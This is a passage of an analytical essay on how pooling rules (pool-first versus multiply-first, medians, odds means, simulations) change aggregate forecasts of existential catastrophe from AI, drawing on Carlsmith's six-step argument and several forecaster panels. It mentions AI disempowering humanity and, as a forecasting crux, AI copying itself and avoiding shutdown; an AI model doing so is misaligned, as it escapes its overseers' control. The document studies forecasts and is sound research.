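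Lifland gave 30% for the six-step route, which is exactly the product of his step probabilities, and about 35% to 40% for an existential catastrophe from AI by any route. The two numbers are consistent because the second covers more routes. He had doubts about the six-step form, though, because he thought it led readers to ask whether a particular system would take over, when the harder question is whether the world can reach a state in which nobody deploys a system that would.

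### Soares and the six-step form

For the three-premise version in Carlsmith's appendix, Soares gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%, and said that even this was probably too low. Carlsmith had warned that extra premises lower the total when people avoid very high probabilities, and Soares suspected this had happened in the report itself. If people assign about 50% to every step, six steps give about 1.6% and three give 12.5%, with Carlsmith's 5% between them.

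His remedy is to make the later conditional probabilities more extreme. If the first few steps of someone's forecast have all come true, then the forecaster's reasons for listing those steps were probably sound, and some common cause may be driving the rest. This argument concerns one person's beliefs, but the reweighted conditionals for a group also become more extreme. They end at 74% and 94%, while the plain averages for the first five steps are all between 52% and 67%.

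Pooling first can therefore produce the pattern Soares complains about even when no individual forecaster shows it. Kokotajlo is confident that step 5 would follow and Thorstad is confident that it wouldn't, but their average is 48%, which looks like the estimate of a cautious, undecided forecaster.

Carlsmith answered with a prediction that does need every step, that a person will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. In his view, a good argument has the steps the subject requires, and if one underlying factor drives several of them, that factor should be a premise. He doubted that a single fact about the world linked, for example, when the systems become feasible to how hard they are to align. The best link he could think of was that "Eliezer is right about stuff", meaning Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute where Soares works.

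This remark is about panel covariance, though Carlsmith might not have put it that way. He also sketched a two-step argument in which the second step is the probability that Yudkowsky and his colleagues are right. He made some concessions on the steps themselves. Soares thought that few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone, and Carlsmith said he had been thinking of revising his answer to step 5 to link the two more closely.

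Soares views survival as conjunctive. As an illustration, he supposed that humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy and the research culture is competent. If these conditions have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%. Carlsmith replied that there must be some chance of surviving without all three, so the result depends mainly on how sure one is that all three are necessary.

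Soares did give numbers for the six steps in passing, to test his own consistency: 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%. They multiply to 69%, eight points below his answer to the shorter version, which he took as a sign that he had not fully escaped the fallacy either. Adding him to the nine with these answers raises pool-first from 5.6% to 7.6% and multiply-first from 11.2% to 17.0%. The geometric mean of odds is not usable for the two steps where he answered 100%, because a single answer of 100% means infinite odds and makes the pooled probability 100%.

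### Wallace and Anonymous 2

The philosopher David Wallace answered the first five steps with 10%, 80%, 30%, 95% and 75%, and left the sixth blank. The five multiply to 1.7%, and his direct estimate is 2%, so he may have rounded up and treated the last step as certain. Whatever he would have answered for step 6, adding him to the nine gives a multiply-first mean between 10.1% and 10.2%.

Anonymous 2, an academic computer scientist, gave answers that are harder to pool. The answer to step 1 reads as more than 99%, though according to the spreadsheet the reviewer may have meant more than 0.99%. There is no answer to step 3. The last two answers are "far below" 1% and 0.1%, with a note that the reviewer may have misunderstood the final premise. The direct estimate is below 0.001%. In the arithmetic mean of the products, this reviewer's product is effectively zero. The geometric rules need an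 actual number, and "far below 1%" could mean one in a thousand or one in a million. Pool-first needs the missing answer to step 3.

These three reviewers did give direct estimates, so one can pool them for all twelve. With Soares at 77%, the lowest figure he allows, the mean is 16.8%, compared with 13.6% for the nine who completed the form. The median is 2.75% for all twelve and 3.5% for the nine. Restricting the panel to reviewers whose answers fit the six-part form leaves out its most pessimistic member and two of its more optimistic ones.

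## What superforecaster panels and tournaments did

Open Philanthropy had invited some of the twelve reviewers for their known views. It also paid for superforecasters, whom it valued for their record on other questions, to review Carlsmith's report and give their own probabilities for his premises. It lists a $231,000 contract for this work with Good Judgment, a forecasting company. The FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of a cryptocurrency exchange, started the project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took it over when the exchange collapsed.

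### Good Judgment's panel on Carlsmith's premises

Twenty-one superforecasters, ten of them listed as AI experts, each filled in the survey alone in September 2022. Good Judgment then posted the questions on a platform where they could work as a team, challenge each other and revise their answers. Other superforecasters also added forecasts there. Forecasters made their final updates in May 2023. The headline figure for each question is the median of everyone's last forecast.

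| Step | Carlsmith | Panel median, September 2022 | Panel median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible by 2070 | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment hard | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the figures above | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate, given separately | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

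Multiplying the May medians gives about a 10% chance of a trillion dollars of damage, 0.5% of disempowerment and 0.2% of existential catastrophe. But the panel's median for all six premises together was 1%, five times the 0.2% from multiplying.

Between the two rounds, the product of the median step probabilities fell from 0.9% to 0.2%, while the median overall estimate rose from 0.3% to 1%. Whether discussion appears to have made the panel more or less worried therefore depends on which measure is used. Part of either change may come from the forecasters who joined later.

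The fall in the median for step 6 from 76.5% to 40% probably exaggerates how much opinion changed. Of the 20 superforecasters who gave a usable number for this step in September, nine said 95% or more and seven said 20% or less. The median lay among the four answers in between, where a few changed answers or new members can move it a long way. Carlsmith considers step 6 largely a matter of ethics, and says this makes him less inclined to defer to forecasters on it.

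Several things could explain the gap between 0.2% and 1%. Multiplying the median for each step does not generally give the median of the forecasters' individual products. Some forecasters may also have given an overall estimate that differs from the product of their own steps. The medians may describe somewhat different groups, if the forecasters who joined later answered only some of the questions.

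The public spreadsheet has individual answers only for September 2022, so it doesn't show how much each of these causes contributed to the May gap. The September answers are enough to separate the effect of using medians from the effect of inconsistent individual answers. Eighteen of the 21 forecasters gave a probability for every step and an overall probability, and the figures below are new calculations from their answers.

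| Rule, 18 superforecasters | Pool-first | Multiply-first | Direct estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1.1% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| Median | 1.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

In September, taking the median for each step and then multiplying gave 1.3%. Multiplying each forecaster's own steps first and then taking the median gave 0.2%, close to the 0.3% median of the direct estimates. The behaviour of medians therefore accounts for almost all of the September gap between the pool-first figure and the direct estimates. In May, however, the pool-first figure was lower than the direct estimates, and the published data don't show what changed between the rounds.

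With the arithmetic mean, multiplying each forecaster's step probabilities before averaging gives a higher figure than averaging each step first, as it did for Carlsmith's earlier reviewers. Here the difference depends on one superforecaster, listed as a non-expert on AI, who answered 100% on both step 3 and step 4. That forecaster's product is 16%, more than half the sum of all 18 products. Without that forecaster, both orders give 0.8%. The geometric mean of odds can't be used on these answers because several forecasters put a step at 100% and one entry is listed as 0.0%.

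### The multiple-stage fallacy

Good Judgment's survey included one question that the earlier reviewers didn't get, about the multiple-stage fallacy. It mentioned the two biases Carlsmith had warned of, incomplete conditioning and reluctance to give extreme probabilities. It asked forecasters whether the product of their step probabilities differed significantly from the probability they would have given directly to "existential catastrophe by 2070 from worlds where all of 1-6 are true", and if so, in which direction.

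Small errors of this kind compound. If a forecaster sets the probability of each of six steps a tenth too low, such as 81% instead of 90%, the final estimate will be 0.9⁶, or 53%, of the correct one. With 12 steps, it would be 28%.

The spreadsheet has no column for the replies to this question, but it lists each forecaster's step probabilities and overall estimate, so the same comparison is possible. For 13 of the 18 forecasters, the product of the steps matches the overall estimate apart from rounding. Of the other five, four gave an overall estimate above their product, and one, whose product was 16%, gave 12%. At first glance, this mostly upward pattern gives the critics some support.

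But the two largest gaps between a forecaster's overall estimate and the product of their steps may be mistakes. One AI expert's steps multiply to 0.007%, against an overall estimate of 5%. Another's multiply to 0.4%, against 15%. Both overall estimates are identical to the forecaster's number for step 5, so the forecasters may have misread the last box as asking for a conditional probability, or copied the wrong figure. Without these two, the mean overall estimate is 1.7% and the mean product is 1.8%, so the apparent correction disappears.

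A third departure may also have an innocent explanation, at least in part. One expert gave two sets of answers, for two definitions of strategic awareness, and Carlsmith averaged them in the spreadsheet. The averaged steps multiply to 0.005%, but the averaged overall estimate is 0.1%. Averaging the steps before multiplying them is pool-first applied to one person, and it can explain at most part of this gap. Even if the expert's two sets of answers lined up as closely as possible, the average of their two products could not exceed about 0.03%.

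A forecaster outside the 18 gave the other unusual entry, writing "20% or around 0%" for the overall probability. That person's step probabilities multiply to 0.0002%. The forecaster may have reported both an intuitive estimate and the product of the steps, though they also gave 20% for step 6.

As with the earlier reviewers, agreement between the two columns is weak evidence against the fallacy, because forecasters may have multiplied their steps to get the overall estimate. The spread of the answers is somewhat better evidence. These forecasters were generally willing to give extreme answers, since 19 of their 108 step probabilities were 95% or higher and eight were 1% or lower. On step 5, though, the highest answer was 70%. A low product in this panel usually comes from one or two steps that the forecaster thought unlikely, and less often from a string of timid answers near 50%.

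### The same panel on a different question

Good Judgment also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any work a person can. It asked how likely it is, assuming AGI exists by 2070, that losing control of it will drive humanity extinct or drastically curtail humanity's future potential by 2200. The median answer was 6%.

Some of the gap between the 6% and the 1% comes from different conditions, so it doesn't show that the six steps hid most of the risk. The 6% assumes AGI, while the 1% includes the chance that the systems never become feasible. The panel put AGI by 2070 at 40%, so if we treat the medians as one person's beliefs, the 6% falls to roughly 2.4% without that assumption. The panel's question also allows another 130 years for the catastrophe to happen and counts any loss of control, whether or not it passes through Carlsmith's premises. These two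 differences could easily account for the remaining gap between 1% and 2.4%.

The panel's 80% for Carlsmith's systems by 2070 is also twice its 40% for AGI by the same date. Carlsmith points out that the two definitions differ, so both numbers can be right, but he leaves open whether they differ enough to justify so large a gap. Dividing the 1% by 80% gives 1.25% assuming his systems exist, and dividing it by 40% would give 2.5%. So how far the 6% exceeds the six-step estimate depends on which first step one uses.

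### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast risks from AI, nuclear weapons and other sources. They worked in teams through four stages, and FRI offered prizes for good written reasons. Because nobody could wait for outcomes after 2030, FRI rewarded forecasters on those questions for predicting what the other participants would say. One participant later complained that people in their subgroup hardly argued.

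The tournament asked for direct estimates and took their median, so nobody had to choose whether to pool before or after multiplying step probabilities. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, reports that the median probability of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts.

Medians have some problems even without chains of step probabilities. The tournament asked separately about individual risks and the total risk from all causes, so readers can check whether the individual medians add up to the median for the total. These are the superforecasters' medians for 2100.

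| Cause | More than 10% of people die within five years | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered and natural pathogens | 1.8% | 0.012% |
| Other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Sum | 7.98% | 0.47% |
| Total, asked separately | 9.05% | 1% |

The total for extinction is about twice the sum for the individual causes. Overlap between causes can't explain this, because it would make the total smaller than the sum.

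The list may simply leave out some causes. Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* (2020), which Hadshar prints alongside, come from one person, and they behave the same way. His figures for the listed causes add up to about 13.4%, but his total is one in six, or 16.7%. (The essay *the extinction tournament* calls Ord's total 16 times higher than the superforecasters' total. His number covers any existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction, and runs to about 2120.)

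Medians can also produce the gap on their own. Suppose three forecasters each give 1% to a different one of three risks and zero to the other two. Every forecaster's total is 1%, so the median total is 1%, but the median for each risk is zero, so the medians sum to zero. Arithmetic means don't have this problem, because the mean of the forecasters' totals always equals the sum of the mean probabilities for each risk.

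For 2050, the superforecasters' medians for extinction from AI, nuclear weapons and other natural causes add up to 0.04%, but their median for extinction from any cause is 0.3%. The tournament didn't ask about pathogens for that date. Pathogens would need a probability of about 0.26% by 2050 to fill the gap, more than 20 times the 0.012% that superforecasters gave them by 2100. So the gap must come from unlisted causes, from medians not adding up the way individual forecasts do, or from forecasters who gave inconsistent answers. The Institute has published the individual forecasts, which could show how much each contributes.

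After the tournament, many participants also answered conditional questions. In this smaller group, the superforecasters' median for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 0.225%, rising to 1% assuming AGI arrives by 2070. Hadshar describes this as more than a fourfold increase. But the conditional question asked about human extinction without mentioning a cause. The tournament's median for extinction from any cause was already 1% without assuming AGI, so taken literally, the answers imply that AGI would make no difference. The forecasters probably had AI in mind, but a one-word difference between two questions can matter as much as the choice of pooling rule.

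The Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the same survey gave a median of 13% for AGI by 2070. Multiplying 13% by 1% gives 0.13%, a little over half of the 0.225%. If all three figures came from one forecaster, the remaining 0.095% would be the risk in futures without AGI by 2070. But they are separate medians, so there is no reason to expect the remainder to match any forecaster's view.

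The tournament also produced something close to a test of pool-first on a different subject. Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model uses forecasts of hardware costs, spending and algorithmic efficiency to estimate when enough computing power to train transformative AI will be affordable. Transformative AI here means AI that pushes a year's world output above 115% of the previous record. When the Institute used superforecasters' median forecasts for these inputs, the model gave about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, while the superforecasters' median when asked directly was 3.75%.

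Pooling the inputs first gave an answer nine times as high as pooling the direct estimates, but the order of pooling may explain only a small part of the difference. The model also needs an estimate of how much computation transformative AI requires, which the Institute had to take from Cotra because the tournament had no question about it. Superforecasters might also think that affordable computing power isn't enough for transformative AI. If so, they reject the model itself, and no pooling rule could reconcile their inputs with its output.

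The estimates also depended heavily on whose answers were counted. Among the fifth of superforecasters who had best predicted other participants' answers, the median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. Among the top fifth of experts, who numbered only five, it was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all experts. Hadshar warns that superforecasters may have predicted answers well because they knew each other's views from years of discussing forecasts in a fairly small community.

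### An adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, to find out why they disagreed. They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. The sceptics' median probability for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

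The Institute reported the two medians separately, which was sensible because a merged number would reflect the pooling rule more than the participants' views. The arithmetic mean of 0.12% and 20% is 10%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 1.7%, and almost nobody in either group would recognise either figure as their own estimate.

The two groups agreed that AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, which is an early step. The median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. The groups disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people in every relevant way, how often it would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would remain to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. On each of these questions, the concerned group's view makes a catastrophe more likely. If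 a researcher turned the questions into steps, the panel covariance would probably be large.

The concerned group also gave more weight to arguments with several steps, while the sceptics tended to doubt that such arguments help anyone forecast the future. Such a sceptic may accept every step as fairly likely and still give the conclusion a low probability. One reader of the study suggested that the difference came from the debate itself, because the sceptics could point out that nothing like this had ever happened, so the concerned group had to supply a theory of why the future would be different. Another reader noted that the concerned group's summary of its own position began with the claim that avoiding extinction "requires many things to go right", which is also Soares's view.

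Participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their minds about the risk. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI could do things such as copy itself and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of participants, the Institute expected one of the top cruxes to narrow a 22.7-point gap by about 1.2 points.

The study didn't establish how the cruxes were correlated, and the Forecasting Research Institute lists this as an open problem. Suppose a forecaster at 1% would go to 3% on learning that AI can copy itself, and also to 3% on learning that it can write and deploy new AI systems. On learning both, the forecaster might stay at 3% if the second finding adds no new information, or go to about 9% if it is independent evidence of equal strength. Asking about each crux separately doesn't show which of these updates the forecaster would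 make.

### Averages in conditional trees

The Institute addressed the order problem in a study of which questions would be most informative about AI risk. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters and turned their suggestions into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how each answer would change their probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. On average, the new questions that resolve by 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting platforms.

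McCaslin and colleagues measured how informative a question is by its value of information, which depends on how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their mind. A result that would change a forecaster's mind completely adds little to this value if they think it almost certainly won't happen. The researchers calculated a version of this value for each forecaster and then averaged the results, which is the same order as multiply-first.

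The researchers drew one diagram of the experts' views differently because the experts had answered different sets of questions. For each event, they multiplied the whole group's average risk of 17% by the average factor by which the event would change that risk. According to a footnote, the probabilities in the diagram won't reproduce the scores, because averaging the changes across people can "tell a quite different story".

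Multiplying experts' average risk by their average factor can give a very different result from averaging their revised estimates. Suppose one expert puts the risk at 1% and would raise it fivefold, to 5%, if some event happened. Another puts it at 33% and would multiply that by 1.2, to about 40%. Their average risk is 17% and their average factor is 3.1, so a diagram drawn from these averages would show 53% after the event. Neither expert would go above 40%, and their revised estimates average 22%. The gap arises because the expert with the lower estimate has the larger factor, and averaging the factors separately applies some of that increase to the expert who started at 33%.

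Averaging can also hide information. If some news would move one forecaster from 10% to 20% and another from 20% to 10%, their average would stay at 15%. Both consider the news informative, but a reader who sees only the average might conclude that it doesn't matter.

### Samotsvety's trimmed averages

Samotsvety is a small forecasting group with a strong record on public platforms. In 2022, eleven of its members, most of whom had at least read Carlsmith's report, gave direct estimates on AI. For each question, the group removed the highest and lowest answers, then took the geometric mean of the odds for the remaining nine. The pooled chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100, assuming no earlier catastrophe, was 25%, with individual answers ranging from 3% to 91.5%. The pooled chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, assuming AGI arrives by 2070, was 38%.

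These are single answers to whole questions, so Samotsvety didn't have to multiply step probabilities. For an earlier estimate of nuclear risk, the group reportedly trimmed and averaged the forecasts for each component in the same way, then multiplied the results. Trimming complicates this pool-first method, because a forecaster who is extreme on one component may be in the middle on another.

Suppose five forecasters each estimate the probability of two steps. Three say 50% for both, one says 90% then 10%, and one says 10% then 90%. Trimming the answers to each step removes the 90% and the 10%, leaving 50% for each step and a product of 25%. But the two unusual forecasters each have a product of 9%, so trimming the five products removes only one of the 9% answers, along with one of the 25% answers. The geometric mean of odds of the remaining three is 18%. If one unusual forecaster had instead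 said 90% for both steps and the other 10% for both, trimming before or after multiplying would have removed the same two people and given 25%.

The effect of pooling each step's probabilities before multiplying them depends on whether forecasters who give a high probability for one step also tend to do so for the next. Samotsvety's AI forecasts don't show this directly, because the group published ranges without the individual forecasts. It did报告 separately on five members who had not been heavily involved in effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common, before they joined. They gave AGI by 2100 a slightly higher chance than the full group did (77% against 73%) but gave a catastrophe following AGI by 2070 a lower one (23% against 38%). Five people are too few to show whether this is a real pattern. If it is, members who expect AGI are not always the ones who expect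 it to go badly, and pooling each step first might even overstate the risk.

### A median probability and a median year

The Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey whose fifth wave was published in February 2026, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. The Institute's June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, gives a median probability of 80% that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The experts' median year for that agreement, assuming it happens, was 2050.

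For a single expert with those two beliefs, the chance of AGI by 2050 would be 80% × 50%, or 40%. The same multiplication doesn't work for a panel's medians. Here are two invented panels of three experts, both with medians of 80% and 2050.

| | AGI before 2100 | Median year, if before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A, first expert | 95% | 2035 | 80% | 76% |
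| Panel A, second expert | 80% | 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| Panel A, third expert | 30% | 2080 | 10% | 3% |
| Panel B, first expert | 95% | 2080 | 10% | 9.5% |
| Panel B, second expert | 80% | 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| Panel B, third expert | 30% | 2035 | 80% | 24% |

In panel A, the experts who are confident about AGI also expect it early, and the median chance of AGI by 2050 is 40%. In panel B, the confident expert expects it late and the doubtful expert thinks it will come early or not at all, and the median is 24%. The arithmetic means of the last column are also about 40% and 24%. Someone who knows only the two published medians can't tell which panel answered.

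Panel A may seem more natural, since people who expect fast progress should be more confident and give earlier dates. Panel B is also possible, because an expert might think that current methods will either succeed within ten years or reach a dead end.

Even the second expert's overall median year for AGI is later than 2050, because that expert's overall chance reaches 50% only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. The third expert's overall chance doesn't reach 50% before 2100, but that expert can still answer the conditional question and so helps to set the panel's median of 2050.

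## Simulations that draw each step from a different person

Researchers can also combine a panel's answers with a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the result and repeats this thousands of times. This produces a distribution of results as well as an average. The researcher has to decide whether all the values in one run should come from the same person.

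If a program simulates Ann and Ben's two steps by picking one of them for each whole run, the average is 41%, which is the multiply-first answer. If it picks again at each step, the average is 25%, which is the pool-first answer, even though the program never averages their step probabilities.

### The survey and the algorithm

The simulation in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), by Alex Bates, a health economist who writes online as Froolow, takes each step's probability from a newly picked person. He entered the essay in a contest that the FTX Future Fund ran to test its views on AI. The Fund put the chance of catastrophe, once AGI exists, at about 15%, and gave 3% as an example of an estimate low enough to change its direction. Froolow's headline figure was 1.6%.

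He surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves full or marginal experts. His six steps follow Carlsmith's, except that they assume AGI exists and include a step to exclude disasters that people cause by deliberately giving an AI system a catastrophic task.

| Step, given AGI and the earlier steps | All respondents | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
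| Aligned systems much harder to build at first | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI gets inputs that let it do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It disempowers nearly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the figures above | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Direct estimate | 23.2% | 39.1% |

The figures that the essay's table calls averages are, apart from the products, geometric means of odds converted back into probabilities. This method doesn't work with answers of 0% or 100%, so Froolow changed them to 1% and 99%. As he points out, someone who answered 99.9% is therefore treated as more certain than someone who answered 100%.

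For each of the six steps, the simulation picks one person at random from all respondents and uses that person's answer. It multiplies the six answers, records the product, and repeats this 5,000 times. About half the products were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. The 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds of all 5,000 products, which Froolow had to approximate because his spreadsheet could not calculate it exactly.

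Froolow took the method from a 2018 paper on the Fermi paradox by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord. The paradox is that reasonable-looking estimates imply many alien civilisations, yet nobody has seen any sign of one. By Froolow's account, the three collected published estimates for each factor in the Drake equation, which multiplies the factors to get the number of civilisations. They then repeatedly picked one estimate per factor at random. The average number of civilisations across the runs can be enormous even if most runs produce none. Froolow borrows an illustration from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which God tosses a coin and creates ten billion civilisations on heads and none on tails. The average is five billion, but seeing no civilisations would only mean that the coin had landed tails.

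A reader of the essay objected that the illustration does not carry over to probabilities. If God's coin decides between a 3% and a 33% chance of extinction, the average of the two, 18%, is the probability of extinction. An average of five billion civilisations, by contrast, is a poor guide to whether there are any.

### Why the simulated mean is the pool-first answer

Let pⱼ(i) be respondent i's answer to step j, with n respondents and k steps. Each run picks a respondent independently for every step, so there are nᵏ equally likely combinations. The average product over all the combinations is

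[sum of p₁(a) × p₂(b) × … × pₖ(z) over every choice of a, b, …, z] / nᵏ = mean(p₁) × mean(p₂) × … × mean(pₖ).

The two sides are equal because multiplying out the k sums on the right produces each combination exactly once. By the law of large numbers, the average of the runs approaches this figure as the number of runs grows.

The simulation draws each step's answer independently from the whole panel, so the drawn answers have zero covariance even if the respondents' own answers are perfectly correlated. Shuffling each column of the survey spreadsheet separately, until no row belonged to a real person, would not change the distribution of results.

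Forty-two respondents and six steps give about 5.5 billion combinations of answers, only 42 of which describe what one respondent believes. The chance that a given run takes all its answers from the same person is about 1 in 131 million, so in all likelihood none of the 5,000 runs did.

Another reader worked out the same result in the essay's comments and asked Froolow to test it. The arithmetic means of the six steps multiply to 9.74%, and the mean of the simulated products was 9.65%. Froolow attributed the difference to missing answers. It could also be chance, because the results are so spread out that the average of 5,000 runs will typically differ from the true mean by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

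### Seven figures from one survey

At a reader's suggestion, Froolow also multiplied each respondent's own six answers. With those results, we can compare the simulation with the two ordinary orders of pooling.

| Method | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Pool-first | 9.74% | 18.7% |
| Simulation, new person at each step | 9.65% | 1.6% |
| Multiply-first | 17.3% | 2.3% |
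| Direct estimates | not given | 23.2% |

Under the arithmetic mean, keeping each respondent's answers together gives a risk estimate nearly twice as high as drawing each step from a different person. The simulation lowered the estimate by about 7.6 percentage points. Apart from any effect of missing answers, that whole difference comes from covariance across the panel between answers to different steps.

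Most of the fall from 18.7% to 1.6%, which Froolow describes as the effect of taking uncertainty into account, requires no simulation. Applying the geometric mean of odds to each forecaster's final product, instead of to the single steps, lowers the estimate from 18.7% to 2.3%, and this change can never raise the estimate. Drawing each step from a different person then lowers it to 1.6%.

The second reduction also comes from breaking up people's answers, though less directly than under the arithmetic mean. The log odds of a product P are log P − log(1 − P). Mixing respondents' answers doesn't change the average of log P, because log P is the sum of the logs of the step answers, and each answer is used equally often either way. The whole difference therefore comes from −log(1 − P), which is close to zero for most products and large only for those near 100%. Products near 100% come from respondents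 who give high probabilities at every step, and mixing makes such products rare. For Ann and Ben, the geometric mean of odds is 17.2% for their own products and 12.5% for the four mixed ones.

The table also casts doubt on Froolow's conclusion that people's answers were consistent, which he drew from comparing the 18.7% with the direct estimate of 23.2%. The 18.7% is the product of the pooled steps, and no respondent's own answers have to multiply to anything near it. Multiplying each respondent's answers first and then pooling the products under the same rule gives 2.3%, a tenth of the direct estimate. Some respondents with very low products evidently gave much higher numbers when asked directly. They may have been thinking of routes to catastrophe outside the six steps, or they may not have noticed how low a probability their own answers implied. A few extreme respondents could account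 for much of the gap, since this rule is so sensitive to tiny probabilities.

Whether the essay's result would have counted as a major update for the Future Fund depends on the rule used to summarize the simulated products. Froolow understood the Fund to treat anything between 7% and 35% as too close to its own view to qualify. The essay's 1.6% is far below that range, but the mean of the same products is inside it.

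### What the simulated worlds are

Froolow cared more about the spread of results than about the 1.6%. He read the spread as a distribution of worlds we might live in, and concluded that we more likely than not live in one where the risk is below 3%. He therefore argued that a funder should prepare one strategy for a low-risk world and another for a high-risk one, and pay to find out which we live in.

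He argues that the spread is lopsided because the other draws in a run cannot make up for a low one. If a run draws 60% four times and then 10%, its product is about 1.3%, and even 100% on the last step cannot raise it. This is true of a single run, and it explains why the typical run comes out below the average. But it is no reason to lower the average itself, because the rare runs with high draws on every step make up the difference exactly.

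The spread is also hard to reconcile with the headline figure of 1.6%. If 5% of the worlds have a risk of at least 50%, those worlds alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall probability. A reader made this objection using similar figures from the essay's charts. Froolow replied that he had only a weak preference for the geometric mean of odds, and that the distribution was what mattered.

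But the distribution may not describe possible worlds at all. A reader imagined two respondents who both give a 50% chance of survival. The first thinks a literal coin toss in 2040 will decide the outcome. The second thinks the alignment problem (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) is either very easy, with a 99% chance of survival, or very hard, with a 1% chance, and can't tell which. The simulation treats them identically, although only the second believes in separate low-risk and high-risk worlds. It measures how much respondents disagree, and a separate argument is needed to show that their disagreement matches the range of ways the world might be.

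Froolow defended his approach by comparing it to buying a house in an area with a 10% yearly risk of fire. A builder tells the buyer that an electrician wired some of the houses badly, so those have a 50% yearly risk and the others have a 1% risk. The buyer's house has one risk or the other, and it would be valuable to find out which.

The comparison supports looking at distributions but counts against redrawing the respondent at every step. For the average to be 10%, Smith must have wired about 18% of the houses. If a house catches fire in its first year, the chance that Smith wired it rises to about 92%, and the risk for the second year rises to 46%. The chance of a fire in both years is therefore 4.6%. A simulation built like Froolow's would pick a new electrician for the second year and put that chance at 10% × 10%, or 1%.

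### Respondents with several low answers

Mixing people also spreads low answers over more of the results. In reply to a critic, Froolow counted the respondents who gave at least one step a probability below 10%. Five did so on one step, two on two steps, two on three and one on four, for a total of 19 low answers from ten people.

Ten people are 24% of the respondents, so at most 24% of real products contain a low answer. If everyone answered every question, the 19 low answers are about 7.5% of the 252 in the survey. When each step is a fresh draw, at least 37% of the simulated products will contain a low answer, and all of those products will be below 10%. Some of the simulated low-risk worlds therefore come from mixing a few people's low answers with everyone else's.

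One reader predicted this without the counts, noting that a person with three extreme answers could affect about three times as many simulated results as real ones. Another noticed that two of the three lowest numbers in the table for Carlsmith's reviewers, on whom Froolow had also tried the method, came from the same person, David Thorstad. He is one of the nine reviewers who gave complete sets of answers, but 21% of simulated runs drawn from those sets would include at least one of his two tiny answers. The mean of such a simulation would converge to the panel's pool-first figure of 5.6%, which is half its multiply-first figure.

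Froolow took the counts as some evidence of a general tendency towards optimism, though not enough to change his conclusion. They look like stronger evidence than that. If the 19 low answers had been spread at random among the 42 respondents, we would expect 0.3 respondents to have given three or more, but three did.

The first of these readers asked what would happen if Froolow dropped the most extreme answers to each question, as Samotsvety does. Froolow removed the top and bottom tenth of answers to every step and ran the simulation again. The geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to about 7%, and far fewer runs gave very low risks. After trimming, only one step, whether AI goes on to disempower humanity, still had answers spread over a factor of ten or more, so the mechanism he had described hardly applied. He called this an important limitation he had overlooked.

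Whether to trim depends on why the lowest respondents answered as they did. One who has studied how to contain a hostile system may have good reason to say 1%, while another may have misread the question. Froolow admitted that several of his questions were ambiguous and that respondents had interpreted the word "alignment" in different ways.

### Correlated answers

Froolow acknowledged the main problem in the essay, calling the method "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". His example is that AI might first arrive as a simulation of a human brain, in which case aligning it could be easy, because a simulated person already has human values. The answer drawn about how likely AI is to arrive should therefore affect the answer drawn about alignment, but in his simulation it does not. He tried a correction but thought it needed a better statistician.

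In that example the two events depend on each other, and a respondent who answers both questions properly will already have allowed for that. But when two people supply the answers, the first may think AI is likely because brain simulation looks promising, while the second has never considered brain simulation and answers the alignment question with some other technology in mind. Their two probabilities then apply to different scenarios, and multiplying them doesn't give the probability of either one.

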